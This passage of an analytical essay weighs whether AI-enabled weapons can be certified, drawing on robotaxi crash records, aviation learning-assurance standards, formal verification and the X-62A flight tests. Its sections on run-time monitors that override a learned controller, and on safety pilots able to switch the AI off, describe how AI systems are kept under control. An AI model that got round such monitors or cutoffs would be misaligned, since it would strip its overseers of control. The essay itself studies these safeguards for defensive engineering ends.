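She spent almost a year in hospital. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) reports that she received a settlement of about $10 million, that California regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about the crash, and that General Motors, its owner, closed Cruise in December 2024. The dishonesty also matters to the wider argument because Cummings and her critics both rely on crash reports that the companies write themselves.

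Cummings says the car dragged the woman because computer-vision AI has no memory and "forgot" her. That can't be quite right as a general account, since software that predicts a collision seven seconds ahead must be tracking objects over time. The software failed to keep track of a person it could no longer see. Robotaxi designers also chose to have cars pull over after a problem, assuming that a car is safer out of traffic. Engineers using ordinary hazard analysis could have asked where a pedestrian might be after an impact, and required the car to stay still until someone had checked. The crash is therefore evidence of weak engineering as well as of the limits of learned perception.

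An earlier Cruise crash fits the skeptics' case better. In March 2023 one of the company's cars drove into the back of an articulated city bus, which has two rigid sections joined by a flexible one. Cummings writes that experts had thought such a crash almost impossible at low speed for a car with lidar, which measures distance by laser. Cruise admitted that the sensors had detected the bus, but the software did not identify it correctly and in effect filtered out the rear section. More sensors would not have helped, because the error was in how the software interpreted the sensor data.

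Waymo's best-known failure involved a rule that engineers could have written down in advance. American drivers must not pass a school bus that has stopped for children, but Waymo's cars kept doing so, and in December 2025 the company recalled the software in its whole fleet. Nobody was hurt. Under DO-178C, a developer would have traced that rule to a test. In January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody aboard struck a nine-year-old who was crossing mid-block in a school zone in Santa Monica, according to a preliminary notice from federal accident investigators, the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The child had minor injuries. That evidence alone doesn't show whether an attentive human driver would have stopped in time.

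### Waymo's safety record

Robotaxis appear to hurt far fewer people than human drivers do, although they should be hurting many if Cummings's account were complete. In September 2026 Waymo reported that its cars had driven more than 270 million driverless miles by the end of June. It said they had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and in 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The company's online table gives the second reduction as 55 crashes, which implies that about three happened when about 58 would have been expected. Luck could hardly explain a gap that large, even though three is a small number.

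An earlier peer-reviewed study in Traffic Injury Prevention covered 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary, injury crashes fell by 92% for pedestrians, 82% for cyclists and 96% at intersections.

These are a company's figures for its own product, so the work by Teoh and colleagues is a valuable outside check. They began with 1,692 federal reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and incidents that did not qualify, which left 736 crashes across all companies. After reading each account, they judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of these crashes to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

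That filtering probably explains much of the conflict with Cummings's crash rates. Land Line reports that she and Bauchwitz put Waymo at about 1,000 crashes per 100 million miles, compared with 224 for the average driver and nearly 1,400 for people driving for services such as Uber. At the time, self-driving companies had to report incidents as small as a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers fail to report around half of their crashes. Cummings considered the comparison of rates scientifically invalid, so she turned to causes. In the podcast she said that Waymo would need to drive at least 250 million miles before anyone could compare it properly with human drivers, and it has now driven that far.

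The comparison still has limits:

- Waymo supplies the mileage, and the judgement about which crashes a person would report is subjective.
- Many of the cars are empty, so a crash has fewer people to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that nearly half of the company's miles in the state carry no passenger.
- The average human driver includes drunk and distracted ones, and Teoh's team warn that beating that average does not make a car safe.
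- The advantage varies by place. It was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, where Cummings's evidence is concentrated.

Deaths are even harder to compare. Human drivers in the IIHS study had about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to have about one in the 50 million miles Waymo drove. Waymo had none. By the 3/n rule, that supports only the claim that Waymo's rate is below 6 per 100 million miles, which is nearly three times the human rate.

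The most useful limit of the IIHS study for judging weapons is that Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during it. They later did, until California ordered them off in November 2026. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the state called the cars an "imminent hazard" after repeated incidents in construction zones, and that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Regulators were responding to incidents rather than a measured crash rate, so the cars may still have been safer than human drivers on freeways. But no one could tell from the cars' excellent record on city streets how they would handle freeway roadworks, and Cummings's argument about brittleness predicts this kind of unexpected failure.

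### Who is driving?

Cummings also responds to the safety figures by arguing that no company operates a true self-driving car. She says they all employ remote staff who interpret scenes for the cars and give them commands, or who take over the driving from a remote cockpit. She concludes that any claim that AI drives better than people is false.

The public record doesn't show how much remote staff contribute to the driving. Teoh and colleagues note that Waymo is known to use remote assistance, yet its driverless crash reports list no operator. Cruise's reports list a remote operator, but the federal form uses the same code for steering a car remotely and for advising it. Readers can't tell from these reports whether anyone was helping when a crash happened, or how often staff help in ordinary driving.

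Cummings is right that the safety record depends on both software and staff, but her conclusion is too strong. It conflicts with her complaint in the podcast that communications with the cars are too patchy and slow for remote staff to stop a bad situation once it has started. If that is true, staff can't be the ones braking when a cyclist swerves, and the software is mostly responsible for avoiding that kind of crash. Staff probably do more to keep a car out of trouble when its software can't interpret a situation, for example by guiding it around a closed road.

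Her point about remote help is a good one for weapons. Self-driving cars can ask for help because they can usually wait for it, but a weapon intercepting a missile has no time to wait. Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* explains that Waymo and Cruise had their cars default to inaction in unfamiliar situations. Stopping usually gives a person time to work out what is wrong, though it isn't always safe, and Cruise cars have blocked ambulances and fire engines.

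### From cars to weapons

Self-driving cars and weapons both have to handle rare events that their training data may not cover, and their developers are under pressure to deploy early. Cummings counts ten years of research and development, four of them military, before self-driving cars entered limited commercial service in 2015, compared with 30 years for military drones. She also complains that car companies do not share what they learn from accidents, whereas commercial aviation did when it introduced more automation in the 1990s. Companies that sell secret weapons are unlikely to share more than car companies do.

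The analogy between cars and weapons is weakest on false detections, where Cummings relies on it most. A perception system's rate of false detections depends partly on how much evidence its designers require before it acts. A car's designers have reason to set that threshold low, because braking for a shadow is usually less harmful than driving into a child. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, which covers a review of 78 serious Waymo crashes, found that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were nearly always being too cautious. A weapon's designers could set the threshold high and accept that it will miss some real targets. So even an accurate rate of phantom braking in cars would not predict the rate of false detections in weapons. The consequences also differ, but this difference supports Cummings's argument, because a weapon that acts on a false detection may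 kill someone.

The lack of a safe stop supports her argument more strongly for fast defensive systems than for slow attacks. A defensive weapon that holds its fire may let a missile through. A drone searching for vehicles can hold its fire when a target's identity is uncertain, and this endangers civilians below less than a robotaxi stopping in traffic endangers the people around it.

The scarcity of data supports Cummings's argument almost everywhere. Waymo had to drive tens of millions of miles on public roads, among real bystanders, before outsiders could say much about its injury rate. Cummings points out that the public bore the risk of that testing because state agencies judged it worthwhile, and she argues that nobody could justify testing weapons in the same way. No weapon is likely to build up a comparable record in peacetime. A wartime record would also be flawed because the enemy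 would be trying to spoil it, whereas other road users, even careless ones, mostly want to avoid a crash.

Her case could be weaker for weapons, where a higher error rate may be acceptable. A city loses little by refusing to license robotaxis, but an army that refuses a weapon may have to rely on something worse, such as a tired crew or a less accurate bomb. Commanders already accept risks that no transport regulator would. A targeting system might be worth fielding with an error rate that would be intolerable in a taxi, provided the rate was known.

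Waymo's record is the best evidence that learned systems can be reliable enough for some jobs on which lives depend, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone can certify them. Certification requires evidence of safety before a system is used. American vehicle makers certify their own products, and regulators step in with recalls when something goes wrong, so the strongest evidence for Waymo's safety came after its cars were already carrying passengers.

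## Proposed ways to assure AI weapons, and the disagreement over them

Aviation engineers are trying to work out how developers could gather such evidence before a learned system enters service. Their main answer is learning assurance, which Bezzecchi and colleagues describe as ordinary development assurance extended to data and training. Since nobody can check why each weight has its value, the developer instead checks everything that went into producing the weights.

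The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983 turns this idea into a process. The developer writes requirements for the learned component, sets quality criteria for the data, and divides the data into sets for training, validation and testing. After training the model, engineers verify it against the requirements. They then convert it to run on the aircraft's hardware and show that the conversion has not degraded its performance. DO-178C applies to the resulting code as before. An auditor can therefore trace the model to its data and training run, but still can't determine why it made a particular decision.

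According to SAE International and EUROCAE, the first issue covers only supervised models (those trained on labelled examples) that stop learning before use, and only up to level C. It also leaves out information security and human factors, which matter a great deal in a weapon because enemies will try to hack it and frightened people will operate it. The committee has not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B.

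The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee was aiming to publish the standard in June 2026. But in late October its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The FAA has a more basic objection. It thinks the draft concentrates on how developers build a model and doesn't deal enough with how the finished model behaves. It wants evidence about the deployed system, such as its expected error and how much its output shifts when the input changes slightly.

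EASA is writing rules based on learning assurance. In November 2025 it proposed specifications on AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work alongside them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that comments closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to them in September. It also reported that a second proposal would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In June EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and "advanced automation", in which the human user may not be present. Advanced automation is closer to an autonomous weapon, but the paper is guidance for civil aviation and was open for comment until August.

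EASA also wants developers to quantify how well a network generalises to new data. These calculations normally assume that the new data come from the same source as the training data, but an enemy will try to make that assumption false.

DO-178C's levels describe aircraft failures, so assigning one to a decision to fire is an inference. A wrong decision could kill bystanders or friendly troops, which would most naturally make it level A or B. If so, the draft standard does not extend to the level a weapon would need. EASA has likewise said it will not initially accept learned components at those two levels.

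### Proving what a network will do

Testing tries inputs one at a time, whereas formal verification uses mathematics to prove something about every input in a range. Bezzecchi and colleagues list it among the methods under exploration for learned systems. An invented network, small enough to check by hand, shows how it works. The network takes two sensor readings, a and b, and calculates:

h₁ = max(0, a − b)

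h₂ = max(0, a + b − 0.5)

score = h₁ − h₂

The weapon fires if the score is above zero. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, the score is 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, so the weapon holds fire. If either reading could be wrong by up to 0.05, h₁ is at most 0.2 and h₂ is at least 0.3, so the score cannot exceed −0.1. This shows, without anyone having to test any of the readings, that the weapon will hold fire for every pair in that range.

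If the readings could be wrong by 0.1, the same method fails because it overestimates the highest possible score. It allows h₁ to be as high as 0.3 and h₂ as low as 0.2, which would give a score of 0.1. But h₁ is 0.3 only when a is 0.6, and h₂ is 0.2 only when a is 0.4, so the two can't occur together. A more careful calculation shows that the score still never exceeds −0.1. Verification software does this calculation by splitting the problem into cases, but at worst the number of cases doubles with each additional neuron, and large vision networks have a great many neurons.

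Faster computers would help with that, but not with the problem of deciding what to prove. A proof that covers small changes to one picture of a bus does not cover a picture of the same bus on its side, because nearly every pixel is different. Nobody can write down the set of all images that show a friendly truck, so nobody can use the software to prove that the network handles them correctly.

### A monitor on a fighter jet

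A run-time monitor is a simple program, assured by conventional methods, that overrides any command from the learned component that would break a limit, so engineers don't have to prove anything about the component itself. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), Singletary, Cohen and colleagues describe a monitor called Guardrails, which they tested on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified for research.

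Guardrails needs a model of how the aircraft moves, a formula that shows whether the aircraft is inside its limits, and a backup manoeuvre such as returning to level flight. It keeps calculating what would happen if the backup manoeuvre started immediately. Suppose the aircraft must stay above 5,000 feet and is in a dive that takes 700 feet to pull out of (both figures are invented). At 6,000 feet it has 300 feet to spare, and at 5,700 feet it has none. As the margin shrinks, Guardrails blends the pilot's command with the backup manoeuvre, using a number λ that runs from 0 (full pilot control) to 1 (full backup control).

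The team flew 14 test scenarios over five flights. The aircraft stayed within its limits on g-forces, altitude and where it could fly, even when the pilot tried to break them. Guardrails was supervising a human pilot in these flights. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes an earlier simulation in which a neural network flew a model of the same jet towards another aircraft, and a monitor steered the jet away.

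A monitor also has to act early enough. Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020) concluded in *Final Report AFE 87* that monitors could keep learned systems adequately safe, provided they could detect and intercept bad behaviour in time. The report came from a project whose members included Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and NASA.

### The dogfights over Edwards

The US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, have also had learned agents fly the real X-62A, starting in December 2022, and matched them against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. The agents had learned to dogfight in simulation. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that early versions beat human pilots five times out of five in simulators, but had not yet been trained to follow safety rules or respect weapons engagement zones. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights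 Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, those simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, and the team added one before the live dogfights.

The other safeguards relied mostly on people and procedures. The team waited to fly the agents until they were routinely safe in simulation, and flew defensive manoeuvres before attacking ones. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off. According to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), an Air Force account, they never had to during the dogfights, although the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

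Kohler writes that the flights proved that non-deterministic AI can be used safely in aerospace. They did show that a learned agent can fly a fighter under close supervision, which many engineers would have doubted a few years earlier, but they are weak evidence for certification. Kohler counts 21 test flights, while the magazine counts 21 before the dogfights began. By the 3/n rule, 21 flights without a takeover show only that pilots would need to step in on fewer than about one flight in seven. That estimate also assumes the software stayed the same, but the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over those flights.

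*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyzes the hazards of a planned test of a neural-network wingman. The plan combined a monitor with a safety pilot and required a simulation of every scenario before flight. The paper notes that its safety analysis covers only part of what an operational system would need.

### Why a lawful target is harder to check than an altitude

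The X-62A's weapons were simulated, so the flights provide little evidence about choosing targets, and a monitor that works for flying would be much less useful for that task. An engineer can write a flight limit, such as a minimum altitude of 5,000 feet, as a formula and measure everything in it, but no such formula exists for a lawful target. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Whether a target is lawful can depend on whether a man holding a rifle is trying to surrender, which no instrument measures. A monitor that checked for this would have to recognise people and what they were doing, so it would almost certainly need its own neural network, which would also have to be certified.

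Engineers of civilian systems can often get around this problem by checking a network's output against other instruments. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a landing system in which a network finds the runway in a camera image and other aircraft systems compare the result with radio landing aids, satellite navigation and inertial sensors. Such checks are harder for a weapon that has to identify enemy trucks, because runways have fixed, charted positions, while trucks move and their crews want to conceal which side they belong to.

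A monitor could still enforce the parts of a commander's orders that can be expressed as numbers. It could keep a weapon inside an approved area, end its mission on time, or stop it from firing near the listed coordinates of a hospital. These limits are useful, but they depend on the numbers being right. In 1999 the US Air Force bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because it had been given the wrong coordinates, and a monitor that checked the bomb's aim against those coordinates would not have prevented the strike.

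### Meaningful human certification

Cummings drew on two cases for the remedy she proposed in her 2019 essay for Technology and Society. One is the embassy bombing, in which the intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away. Because of faulty maps and a poor review, the bomb hit the embassy and killed three Chinese journalists. In the other case, American fighters shot down the two Black Hawk helicopters in 1994. Someone aboard a US radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but the controller on the same aircraft who was talking to the fighter pilots didn't know. One investigation found that 130 human errors contributed to the accident.

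Planners of attacks on fixed targets usually have days or weeks, while the fighter pilots had very little time. Cummings concludes that human judgement is most valuable before anyone launches a weapon. Campaigners for a ban demand "meaningful human control", but she points out that this could mean pressing a launch button 4,000 miles away or watching a video feed until impact. She would replace it with "meaningful human certification", which would require people to decide in advance which targets to attack and under what conditions. It would separately require proof that the weapon is significantly better than humans at identifying those targets, responding to unexpected events and obeying the rules of engagement.

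She thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already passes when the target is fixed and well mapped. It navigates by matching scenes against stored digital maps, without machine learning, and she considers it much more accurate than a pilot. For moving targets, she judged that no machine-learning vision system would pass in the near future.

Cummings makes two further proposals that would change incentives. American weapon makers are indemnified against battlefield accidents, and she would end that protection, especially for autonomous weapons. She also argues that if a weapon is ever proved better than people, commanders must use it.

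Cummings's scheme would not have prevented the embassy bombing, because a more accurate weapon would still have hit the wrong building. She accepts that people will make mistakes in the first layer, and values the clear line of responsibility when they do.

The second layer has a different weakness, which is that every copy of a network has the same flaw, whereas other crews usually don't repeat a tired crew's mistake. The system would therefore need to be better than humans even in the worst conditions the enemy can arrange, which is far harder to prove than a better average on a test range.

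In 2025 Cummings proposed a moratorium on generative AI until its hallucinations are predictable and developers have access to real-world test facilities. The moratorium would cover even supporting roles in targeting. She notes that soon after OpenAI announced its partnership with Anduril, it cut off a person who had connected ChatGPT to a voice-controlled gun.

### Would a test range find the failures?

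In Cummings's view, learned systems are too unreliable to deploy without close supervision, but they can't mature without exposure to the real world. To address this, she proposes building physical test ranges where developers could stage rare situations under controlled conditions. The ranges would be expensive, and she suggests that governments and companies share the cost.

Physical testing finds things that simulation misses. After the first X-62A flights with learned agents, DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulated results. Cummings's own evidence from cars raises a problem for her proposal, however, because by her account the most common kinds of robotaxi crash emerged only on real roads. A test range is much less varied than San Francisco, and it would include an obstacle such as an articulated bus only if someone thought to put one there.

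If a weapon fails in a situation that comes up once in 1,000 encounters, a test range that samples 500 realistic encounters has only a 39% chance of including it. Testers can improve on that by hiring people to fool the weapon with paint, netting, decoys and overturned trucks. A good team would probably find many failures quickly, but the results wouldn't give a failure rate, because the testers chose the conditions to cause trouble. Range tests can therefore give strong grounds for rejecting a weapon but weaker grounds for certifying one. Still, a weapon that survived months of determined attempts to fool it would deserve more trust than one tested only in simulation.

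### If people can't supervise the weapon

Elbaum and Panter recommend almost the opposite in a *Foreign Affairs* article that Cummings quotes. They write that human control is "often more nominal than real", and that armed forces should let AI work "without excessive human intervention when the shooting starts". Cummings calls such statements wildly optimistic.

The two sides nearly agree, however, on the facts about supervision. Cummings herself called meaningful human control "illusory" in 2019. Even a fully attentive person takes about half a second to notice a problem and react, and automation bias leads hurried supervisors to defer to the machine. Civil regulators have similar doubts. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Elbaum and Panter treat weak supervision as a reason to let the machine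 act on its own, while Cummings treats it as a reason to demand more proof before anyone switches the machine on. Her reasoning is sounder, because poor human supervision is no evidence that the machine performs well.

Supporters of a ban on offensive autonomous weapons cite the same weakness to argue that nobody should use a weapon beyond meaningful human control. Some compare such weapons with nuclear arms. Cummings replies that a ban could cover precise fire-and-forget missiles that already exist and would rule out future weapons that make fewer mistakes than people, which is a reasonable objection to a badly drafted ban.

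Cummings also argues that a ban is impractical because civilian products use the same AI, and in 2019 she said that bans do not stop rogue actors. Both objections apply equally to her own moratorium, since people also use the language models she would keep out of weapons to write office emails. Governments ban chemical weapons while allowing other uses of chemistry. If they can prohibit one use of generative AI, they can prohibit one use of image classifiers, so the argument has to be about whether they should prohibit it.

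Cummings largely accepts the case for judging weapons against error-prone soldiers. If a certified weapon would kill fewer people by mistake, she thinks it is more ethical to launch it than to rely on a pilot. Unlike more enthusiastic supporters of autonomy, she puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer and the armed service, before the weapon is used. Someone who already believes that the machine is better will see testing as prolonging avoidable human error, and may be right, but can't know that without the tests.

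### Fewer testers, more aircraft

Proof of that kind needs people to do the testing, and Cummings wrote in February 2026 that the US government had "significantly reduced" its AI testing and evaluation workforce, though she gives no figures. She wants the United Nations, NATO and interested countries to fill the gap by agreeing on specific test protocols and sharing test ranges and results. Shared results would be valuable, but armed forces have a reason to withhold them, because a detailed account of how a weapon fails could help an enemy defeat it.

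The Air Force is using lessons from the X-62A in its plans for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that would fly alongside human pilots. In 2024 it expected to field more than a thousand of them within a decade. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, General Mark Kelly, who had recently retired as head of Air Combat Command, warned that pilots would resist the new aircraft unless completely satisfied that it was safe to fly with them.
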